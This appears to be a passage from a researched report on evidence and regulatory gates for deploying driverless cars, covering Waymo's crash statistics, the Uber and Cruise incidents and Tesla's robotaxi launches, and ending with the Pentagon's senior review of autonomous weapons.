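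*e*^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*

In 2016, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as American drivers, who were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

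That distance is only enough to show that a car is no worse than human drivers. Showing that it is somewhat better takes many more miles, because the car's rate and the human rate are close together. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that some demonstrations would take hundreds of billions of miles, and that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

Showing safety on less severe crashes takes fewer miles because they happen more often. The table applies the same formula to other outcomes, using the human crash rates that Waymo publishes for the cities where it operates.

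| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such event |
|---|---|---|
| Death (US average) | 0.0109 | 275 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Crash in which any airbag deploys | 1.61 | 1.9 million |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |

No large fleet avoids every minor crash, so researchers compare crash rates. Large differences take fewer miles to detect. For example, Waymo's cars were in 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed over 71.1 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 117 over the same distance, a difference too large for chance to plausibly explain.

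The 50,000 miles California requires are far too few to show that a driverless car is as safe as a human driver. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about four police-reported crashes per million miles. A system that crashed ten times as often would still have a 13 percent chance of driving 50,000 miles without one. The requirement might catch a terrible system, and it gives engineers time to find problems.

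Minor crashes are also an imperfect predictor of deaths, since a car could be very good at avoiding scrapes and still mishandle some rare, lethal situation. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that crashes with no other vehicle involved and crashes where one car turns across another's path make up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers. So the ratio of minor crashes to deaths among human drivers may not apply to driverless cars.

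### Whether miles from old software count

The formula assumes a constant crash rate, but developers keep changing the software. An update might fix one problem and introduce another. If every new version counted as a new driver, developers would have to start counting miles from zero after each update.

Waymo pools almost all its driverless miles. It argues that splitting them would leave too little data in each group, and that researchers have long pooled different manufacturers' systems when studying features like automatic braking. Recent miles also make up most of the total because the fleet has grown so fast. These are fair reasons to pool miles when measuring whether the programme has reduced crashes so far. But the pooled results don't show that the next release is safe, and Waymo says it uses a separate internal process for that.

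The fleet's size has reduced the problem. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a driver in four metropolitan areas by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). By June 2026 the total for the same areas was about 263 million, an increase of roughly 3.5 million miles a week. At that rate, a software release used for a month would cover about 15 million miles. That is enough to detect a large change in injury crashes but far too few to detect one in deaths, and the cars would already be carrying passengers.

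### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo is the best-documented case, largely because it publishes its mileage. Google started the project in 2009 and kept people behind the wheel on public roads for about eight years. In late 2017, Waymo began running some cars in Chandler, Arizona, with nobody in the driver's seat. It opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, meaning miles without a human driver. The cars often carried no passengers on these miles either.

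Waymo's staff have published peer-reviewed comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers. They take Waymo's crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires and the human rate from police records in the same areas, leaving out freeways. They count crashes regardless of fault. People often don't report minor injury crashes, so Waymo's staff also raise the human injury rate, using an estimate that 32 percent go unreported.

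*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million miles through October 2023. According to Jang's summary, it found 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. A follow-up covering 56.7 million miles found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

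Using similar methods, Waymo reports in its latest figures 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. The second figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers. With a count that small, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction runs from 85 to 99 percent.

It is not yet clear whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo's total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but the simple formula behind that figure assumes no fatal collisions. It no longer applies because in January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco caused a fatal collision that also struck an empty Waymo. Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category and says it still lacks the miles for a meaningful comparison.

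The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, published an outside check in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narrative of every reported crash from mid-2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This rate was 68 percent lower than the 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same areas, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent.

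Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, but that comparison rests on only two crashes. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that judging which crashes people would report is subjective. The mileage figures came from Waymo.

### How much the comparison depends on the benchmark

Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, while IIHS found only 35 percent fewer crashes of all kinds there. Much of the difference comes from the human crash rates used for comparison. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while IIHS puts it at 1.27. IIHS used the whole urban area and didn't correct for unreported crashes. Waymo does correct for them, which raises its human rate by nearly half, and it gives more weight to the dense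 streets where its cars mostly drive.

Waymo's weighting seems more appropriate, since a car that operates downtown should be compared with people who drive downtown. But Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is about half of even the lower human figure, so the choice of benchmark affects the size of its safety advantage more than whether it has one.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because about half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody inside to be hurt. Jang estimates that this explains about 42 percent of the apparent gap in how often driverless and human crashes injure someone. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as injury crashes, so empty seats can't explain most of the reduction in crash rates.

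Some critics accept the numbers but object to the standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the average human driver far too low a bar. That average includes drunk, speeding and distracted drivers, and few people would hire a chauffeur just for being safer than that. Waymo wrote in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that it wanted a benchmark based on "a nominal safe driver". It compares its software with an attentive, sober driver in simulation, but it can't compare their crash rates because nobody knows how many miles such people drive.

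Insurance data provide a partial substitute. In a study that the insurer Swiss Re did with Waymo, Waymo had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims over about 25 million miles than people driving recent cars, which have better safety features than the average car.

### Recalls and federal investigations

A crash rate can also miss dangerous driving that hasn't yet hurt anyone. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo going around a stopped school bus whose lights were flashing. Waymo updated the software on all affected cars by November 17 and filed a formal recall in December.

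The update seems not to have solved the problem. Most of the incidents that NHTSA identified happened after it, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). On November 6, 2026, the agency opened a new review of 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, and NHTSA has not reached a finding. The National Transportation Safety Board is separately investigating a crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

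In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). This doesn't contradict the low crash rates, but tens of millions of uneventful miles provide little evidence about how the cars handle rare events, such as a child stepping out from behind a school bus.

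### Which evidence came before each expansion

Comparing the dates of Waymo's launches with those of its safety data shows what evidence existed each time, even if only Waymo had it.

| Expansion | Evidence from before | Evidence from after |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix area, public service, 2020 | 6.1 million miles with test drivers, and simulations of what would have happened without them | Any useful driverless crash rate |
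| San Francisco, 2022 | Fewer than 1 million driverless miles | The report on the first million miles |
| Los Angeles, 2023 | Two police-reportable collisions in the first million miles | The comparison at 7.14 million miles |
| Austin, 2024 | The comparison at 7.14 million miles | The comparison at 56.7 million miles and the IIHS study |
| Public freeway rides, 2025 | A strong record on city streets | A freeway crash rate, which Waymo has yet to publish |

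The evidence from 2020 had some value, though Waymo published it about three weeks after opening the Phoenix service to the public. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) argues that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor collisions. But test drivers were at the wheel, so when one took over, Waymo had to simulate what the car would have done otherwise.

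The first million driverless miles were too few to show that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions of the kind human drivers typically report to the police. At the human rate in the IIHS study, an average driver would be expected to have about four over that distance, and would have two or fewer about 23 percent of the time. Waymo expanded to Los Angeles that year without statistical proof that its cars were safer, but it had that proof for injury crashes on city streets by the time it reached Austin.

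Waymo describes crash rates as validation after the fact and doesn't claim they were its gate. It says it approves each release through its own safety case, with some independent analysis. That process may have been rigorous, but Waymo ran it and decided when the evidence was enough. Arizona required only a written statement, much like the one Texas now accepts, when the service opened in Phoenix. One condition for saying that a gate held is that someone without a stake in the launch had to approve it on the evidence, and this launch didn't meet that condition.

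Waymo limited the risk by starting small. Its driverless cars covered about 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020, 70,000 in San Francisco in 2022 and 140,000 in Los Angeles in 2023. Average human drivers would cause so few injuries over such distances that a somewhat worse system would not do much harm. The rapid growth came in 2024 and later, after the first good crash comparison. No public document shows that a deadline or a rival determined the dates, although Waymo's internal records might.

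Outsiders can't repeat this exercise for most of Waymo's competitors, including Tesla's robotaxis. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the current system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. California's new rules, however, require companies to report mileage to the state.

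### The case against waiting for certainty

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND study by Kalra and David Groves, compared two policies in hundreds of simulated futures. One allowed driverless cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver, and the other allowed them only once they were 75 or 90 percent safer. The earlier release saved more lives in nearly every scenario, partly because cars on the road would gather experience and improve faster. Over several decades, the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives. Waymo cites this study to explain why it doesn't wait for perfection.

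The argument is persuasive if someone knows that the cars are 10 percent safer, but RAND had described a year earlier how hard that is to establish. By the method above, showing a 10 percent reduction in deaths with 95 percent confidence would take roughly 22 billion miles of driving, even if the observed rate were exactly 10 percent lower. A regulator who followed the 2017 advice would have to rely on the developer's estimate, and an optimistic developer could release a car that was actually 10 percent less safe.

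Early crashes can also delay the technology. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggested that public backlash could stop the industry. Simulations that assume steady adoption leave out this risk. Teoh and colleagues note that the driverless programmes at Uber and Cruise each ended partly because of a single notorious crash.

As a middle course between immediate release and decades of testing, regulators could let a company run a small fleet, require it to publish its crashes and mileage, and allow more cars only after the injury rate had stayed below the human one for a set distance. At human crash rates, a few million miles would be enough to detect a large difference. California now has most of the tools for this, since it collects mileage and can cap a fleet's size, but it has not tied fleet growth to a crash rate.

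## Uber, Cruise and Tesla: decisions made under deadlines and competition

A company can avoid a state's permit requirement by testing in a state that has none. In December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without California's testing permit. It argued that it didn't need one because an employee supervised each car, and that Tesla's Autopilot didn't need one either. The state's DMV revoked the cars' registrations within a week, and Uber sent them to Arizona, which required no testing permit. Fifteen months later, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian there.

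Cruise held every permit California required when one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023. Tesla argued, much as Uber had, that its cars didn't need an autonomous-vehicle testing permit because a human driver had to supervise them. California accepted this argument from Tesla after rejecting it from Uber.

### Uber's crash in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The employee behind the wheel was streaming a television show on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot make rules, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The table follows the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

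| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | The system reclassified her as an unknown object and treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would stay in the next lane |
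| 1.5 | The system classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | The system predicted a collision that it could no longer steer around, and a one-second delay on braking began |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the car began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel, at 39 miles per hour |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber could have foreseen the problem, because its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and it trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers.

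Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make a car brake violently and unnecessarily. The delay applied when avoiding a crash would require braking harder than 0.71 g, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road. It gave the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert her that she needed to. After the delay, the car would brake if the permitted braking could still prevent the crash. If braking could only make the impact less severe, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually.

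The Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Uber fixed both problems before it resumed testing nine months after the crash. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but a British research group got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy.

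With both kinds of braking limited, Uber was relying on the operator. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

### From two operators to one

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two employees in each test car, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. It then moved the system to a less supervised stage by giving both jobs to one person.

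Uber told the NTSB that switching from two operators to one let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made the logging simple enough for one person. A spokesperson told the press that the second employee had been there to collect feedback rather than for safety. But a lone operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and no longer had a colleague beside her who might notice a hazard or see that she was using a phone.

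Uber had a camera pointed at each operator but rarely checked the footage, usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phone use between April 2017 and February 2018. It had no record of reviewing any footage of the operator in the Tempe crash. She spent nearly a third of the trip that ended in the crash looking down.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight, which it traced to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also did the safety manager's job. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said Uber "did not make safety the top priority", as quoted in Insurance Journal's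 *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019). Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### How far Uber's deadlines explain the crash

Uber had deadlines. It planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018, according to *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018). Its new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the programme and was due to take a test ride in April 2018.

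Uber's cars were not close to ready. They struggled to meet an internal target of 13 miles between operator interventions, while Waymo reported more than 5,500 miles in California and General Motors about 1,200, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*. Differences in how companies count interventions are too small to explain the gap of several hundred times between Uber and Waymo. Meanwhile, Uber's total test miles rose from one million in September 2017 to more than three million by the time of the crash.

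The case for schedule pressure is strongest for the switch from two operators per car to one, since Uber said it wanted more cars on the road. Some employees told managers at the time that people working alone would find it harder to stay alert. Uber went ahead even though its cars' performance was a strong reason to keep the second operator.

The evidence about the braking is weaker. Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees in 2018 and saw internal emails. In November 2017, a product manager circulated a document that allowed one "bad experience" per ride in a big demonstration planned for the end of 2018. Two days later, several engineers announced they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. Some employees believed the unit's leaders wanted a smooth ride to impress Khosrowshahi.

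But the engineers gave a safety reason in their email. They wrote that sudden manoeuvres could cause crashes if nearby drivers were not paying attention, and that the operator should already have taken over if the danger was real. This reasoning was poor because it assumed an alert operator just after Uber had made it harder to stay alert, but it may have been sincere. The two-day gap suggests a link with the demonstration but doesn't establish one.

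Business Insider also reported that some employees earned bonuses for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received them and that it had ended the practice. Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, who ran Uber's self-driving truck operations, reportedly warned executives by email that a car had been "damaged nearly every other day" that February. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) quotes the email, which shows that the warning existed but not that a deadline was why nobody acted on it in time.

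Uber faced no outside gate because Arizona did not require companies testing with a person on board to apply, describe their safeguards or file a statement. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require applications with a plan for inattentive operators, and have experts review them before any testing, but the state had done neither by the time the board finished its report in November 2019.

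### California's approval of Cruise

By the summer of 2023, Cruise, which General Motors (GM) owned, could carry passengers around San Francisco in driverless cars at any hour if the rides were free, but it could charge fares only overnight and in part of the city. On August 10, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge at all hours, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023).

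City officials had objected for months. They said the commission had evidence of almost 600 incidents in which driverless cars had interfered with traffic or other street activity, but had not investigated them. After the vote, the City of San Francisco (2023) asked for a stay, partly because the approval set no limits on area, hours or fleet size.

The commission reasoned in the CPUC's *Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise LLC’s Expanded Service* (2023) that Cruise had met the conditions set out in its earlier decisions. None of those conditions required a crash rate at or below that of human drivers. John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer and one of the commissioners who voted in favour, said at the time that he believed in the potential of driverless cars, but that the commission did not yet have the data to compare them with human drivers.

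Cruise passed a real gate, since the commission could have refused, but the review didn't address the most important question. The vote also doesn't deserve much of the blame for what followed, because it concerned fares, and the same car could have been on the same street giving free rides. Its main effect was to make a larger fleet worth running.

The DMV reacted to problems more quickly. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet during the DMV's investigation.

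### The October 2 crash and what Cruise disclosed

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which ran over her and stopped. The system then misclassified the crash as a side impact and, as programmed, began to pull over. The car dragged her 20 feet and severely injured her (Fortune, 2024).

Cruise met the DMV, NHTSA and other officials the next day. By then more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, including some who briefed the officials, but nobody from Cruise mentioned it in the meetings. In its summary of a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, Cruise said its staff had meant to play the whole video, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions. A poor internet connection disrupted the video in some of the meetings.

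The DMV gave a harsher account. It said that Cruise showed it footage ending at the first stop, and that the department learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video only on October 13.

Cruise's early written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, which connection trouble can't explain. In 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report to influence the federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

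### What triggered Cruise's suspension

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. In its *Order of Suspension* (2023), the agency concluded that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, both grounds for suspension under state rules. In a companion order on driverless testing, it added that Cruise's silence about the pullover had made it harder for the agency to evaluate the cars. The CPUC soon suspended Cruise's passenger permit too, KQED reported.

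Either ground might have been enough legally, so the orders don't show which one mattered more. The timing suggests it was the disclosure. The DMV let Cruise keep operating for three weeks after the crash and acted 11 days after receiving the full video. After the fire engine crash in August, it had responded by having Cruise reduce its fleet rather than shut down. Quinn Emanuel reached a similar view, calling the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. But the video also showed a car driving with a person trapped beneath it, and a regulator could reasonably have suspended Cruise for that alone.

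Cruise had a worse crash record than human ride-hail drivers, but this apparently played no part in the decision to take away its permits. The state already had the mileage data needed to calculate Cruise's crash rate, but nobody had set a rate at which it would lose its permits. The industry's clearest demotion so far therefore resulted from a video and Cruise's failure to mention what it showed.

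Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders had been fixated on correcting news reports that blamed their car for the whole crash, but it did not find that they intended to deceive regulators. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's.

There are good reasons to suspect that Cruise expanded too fast under commercial pressure, but no public document shows it skipping a test to meet a deadline. GM had told investors that Cruise could bring in $1 billion a year by 2025 and $50 billion by 2030, and Cruise was competing with Waymo to enter new cities. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that insiders blamed a culture, led by chief executive Kyle Vogt, that put speed ahead of safety. The law firm attributed Cruise's silence in October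 to concern about the company's reputation.

Vogt and his co-founder Daniel Kan resigned that November, and Cruise then laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff (SiliconANGLE (2024)). The fines were comparatively small, at $1.5 million to NHTSA, $500,000 in the criminal case and $112,500 to the CPUC. NHTSA also required a plan for improving Cruise's crash reports, according to CarPro.

GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited the time and money needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. Competition therefore contributed to GM's exit, although it is usually suspected of pushing companies to launch too early. Cruise had lost more than a year to the suspension while Waymo kept growing.

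### How Tesla stayed outside California's permits

California's driverless permits apply to SAE Level 3 and above. Tesla's Full Self-Driving software steers, brakes and turns on city streets, but Tesla tells drivers to supervise it at all times, which makes it Level 2. In letters to the DMV in late 2020, Tesla's lawyers wrote that the city-driving feature was Level 2 and that they expected the final release to be Level 2 too.

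Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, however, said publicly that December that he was extremely confident of reaching Level 5 the next year. In March 2021, DMV officials asked Tesla about statements like this, and an engineering director told them that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality", according to the department's notes.

Tesla's Level 2 label was defensible, since a customer who stopped watching the road would soon have been in trouble. Uber had made the same argument in 2016 and lost, but the level depends on the maker's intent. Uber was testing a prototype for a driverless taxi service, whereas Tesla said it was selling a finished driver-assistance feature. Yet Tesla also promised buyers that the same cars would one day drive themselves, so it was giving different audiences different accounts of its intent.

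Because of the label, Tesla did not have to meet most of the requirements that applied to Cruise and Waymo. About 400,000 customers in North America had the software by the end of 2022, and none of their driving counted as testing. Tesla held California's permit for testing with a driver but logged only 562 miles under it between 2016 and 2024. The state now requires 50,000 miles of such testing before a company can test without a driver.

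In 2022 California's DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla answered that it told drivers to stay attentive, and that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting. In December 2025 the DMV adopted a judge's finding that the names were misleading. It threatened a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licence to sell cars, but dropped the threat in February 2026 after Tesla changed its marketing. Tesla has sued to overturn the finding.

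The outcome made Tesla's advertising fit the Level 2 label better, but did not show whether the label was right or the software was safe. NHTSA has looked more directly at safety, opening an investigation in October 2024 into crashes in fog, glare and other poor visibility. A year later it opened another, covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that Teslas using the software had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. These investigations can lead to recalls, but the software remains in use while they continue.

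### Tesla's forecasts

Musk has given dates for driverless Teslas for a decade.

| Date of forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla never made the demonstration drive |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had no robotaxis in 2020 |
| January 2025 | Paid rides in Austin that June with nobody in the cars to supervise | Rides began in June with a Tesla employee in each car |
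| July 2025 | Driverless rides available to about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Tesla offered rides in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with employees on board |
| October 2025 | No safety monitors in large parts of Austin by the end of the year | A few cars began carrying passengers without monitors in January 2026 |

Tesla's missed dates suggest that deadlines alone didn't determine its decisions. If they had, Tesla would have removed its safety monitors in June 2025, but either caution or software that plainly wasn't ready held it back. It still met the June launch date by launching with monitors. The deadline therefore seems to have determined when the service opened, while the level of supervision seems to have depended on the state of the software.

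Musk also has a personal financial stake in deploying robotaxis. The pay award that Tesla's shareholders approved in November 2025 includes a milestone of one million robotaxis in commercial operation. Showing that this incentive affected any particular release would require Tesla's internal records.

### The Austin launch and the removal of monitors

Tesla opened its Austin service on June 22, 2025, with about a dozen Model Y cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. At the time, Texas had no permit for the company to obtain. A group of state legislators had asked Tesla to wait until September, when a new state law would take effect, but the company declined. Soon after the launch, videos showed the cars breaking traffic laws, and NHTSA asked Tesla for information, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025).

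In January 2026, Tesla began running some Austin cars with no employee inside. The change seems to have reached the whole Austin fleet by August (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*).

The crash data available in January could not have justified the decision. Tesla had reported nine Austin crashes to NHTSA through November 2025, over roughly half a million miles, or about 18 per million miles. Human drivers have about four police-reported crashes per million miles, but the two rates are not directly comparable because federal reports include scrapes that nobody would call the police about. Tesla also had the descriptions of its crashes withheld as confidential, so outsiders could not tell how many were minor or Tesla's fault.

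Even a perfect record over half a million miles would have shown little. At the human injury-crash rate that Waymo uses for its cities, average drivers would have about two such crashes over that distance, and about 15 percent of the time they would have none. Tesla's cars also had a monitor ready to intervene during those miles. Tesla may have had better evidence from simulations or from counts of the monitors' interventions, but it has published none that outsiders could check.

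Like Waymo, Tesla limited the danger by starting with a few cars, but it published nothing comparable to Waymo's early analysis of its test miles.

Tesla filed four more crash reports in July 2026 and classed one as a collision involving a remote operator, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. Motorhead (2026), a critic of the company, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that five interventions by remote staff in recent crash reports cast doubt on Tesla's claim to Level 4. The strength of that argument depends on whether the staff stepped in before or after the cars had reached a safe stop by themselves.

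On September 3, 2026, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a car built without a steering wheel. NHTSA said the next day that it was in contact with Tesla and evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). The cars also lack the mirrors and brake pedals that federal standards typically require (NOTUS, 2026, *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis*).

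American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting these standards, and NHTSA is examining how Tesla certified the Cybercab, according to Gastelu (2026) in *NHTSA Opens Tesla Cybercab Safety Examination*. The standards cover equipment and crash protection, so a Cybercab could meet all of them and still drive badly.

### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla's main defence is its record with customers. It says cars using Full Self-Driving have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. The figure comes from far more driving than any robotaxi company has done, so such a large difference is unlikely to be chance.

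But the figure measures the software and a supervising driver together. If the driver prevents a crash by grabbing the wheel, the software's record still improves. Teslas are also newer than the average American car, and people use the software heavily on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. So the figure may show that a supervised Tesla is safe, but it gives little support for removing the supervisor.

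The trend has also worsened, by Motorhead's reading of the federal data. From January to September 2026, crashes in which an airbag deployed while a Tesla driver-assistance system was in use rose 186 percent off the highway, to 414, and 160 percent on the highway, to 536, compared with the same months of 2025. Miles driven grew more slowly. Part of the increase came from a shift toward city driving, which is harder and rose from 36 to 42 percent of the miles. That shift can't explain the whole increase, because highway crashes also rose faster than highway miles. The rest could be because drivers trust the software more and watch the road less, or because the software got worse.

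### Which gate each company faced

| | Gate | Outcome | Documented pressure | Still inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uber, 2017–18** | None in Arizona | Absent | Uber cut to one operator partly to run more cars, with a launch planned for December 2018 | That the chief executive's ride led engineers to limit the braking |
| **Cruise, 2023** | DMV and CPUC permits | Passed, then withdrawn | GM's revenue targets | That the targets made Cruise expand before it was ready |
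| **Tesla in California** | Driverless permits from Level 3 up | Avoided through the Level 2 label | Musk's public forecasts | That Tesla chose the label to avoid the permits |
| **Tesla in Texas, 2025–26** | None until May 2026 | Absent at the launch and when the first monitors left | A public launch date and Musk's pay award | That either one decided when the monitors left |

Uber's case has the best evidence of schedule pressure, but that may be only because investigators looked hardest there. The NTSB interviewed Uber's staff and obtained its records because someone had died. Nobody has done the same for Tesla's decision to remove its monitors, so the lack of incriminating documents is weak evidence of how Tesla made it.

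California's permits gave officials something to withdraw, although they did not keep an unready system off the road. The DMV could end Cruise's driverless service in the state with a single order. Texas had no equivalent when Tesla's first cars went out without monitors. Texas can now suspend a company's authorisation, but neither state has said what crash rate would lead to a suspension.

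## The Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons

Since 2012, DoD Directive 3000.09 has required a senior review of certain autonomous weapons. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must approve such a weapon before a service can develop it, and three must approve again before troops can use it. The 2023 edition sets out the procedure in detail. Like California's driverless permits, the review has two main stages and officials who can refuse approval, but there is no public record of a specific weapon going through the review.

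### Who approves, and what they have to verify

The review applies to weapons that can select and attack targets without an operator, unless they are exempt. It also applies to weapons with both an autonomous and a semi-autonomous mode, so a service can't avoid it by adding a setting that lets an operator choose the targets. The directive itself doesn't cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed drones.

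The first approval comes before formal development, when a programme stops trying out technology and starts engineering a product. The second comes before fielding, which means making the weapon available for real operations. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, but sending a few prototypes to a war does. The Department of Defense lists what the officials must verify each time:

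| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Who approves** | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| **Human judgment** | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and procedures let them exercise it |
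| **Limits on attacks** | The weapon stays within the intended time and area, and its design accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target | No separate item, though the directive's general policy still applies |
| **Testing** | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | The tests assess the weapon under realistic conditions and show that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it misbehaves |
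| **Safety and security** | The design keeps failures and their consequences to a minimum | The protections work, and someone is monitoring for changes in how and where troops use the weapon |
| **Law** | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

At both stages, weapons that use AI must also follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. A working group supports the officials, with members from the policy, research, acquisition, testing, legal and AI offices and the Joint Staff.

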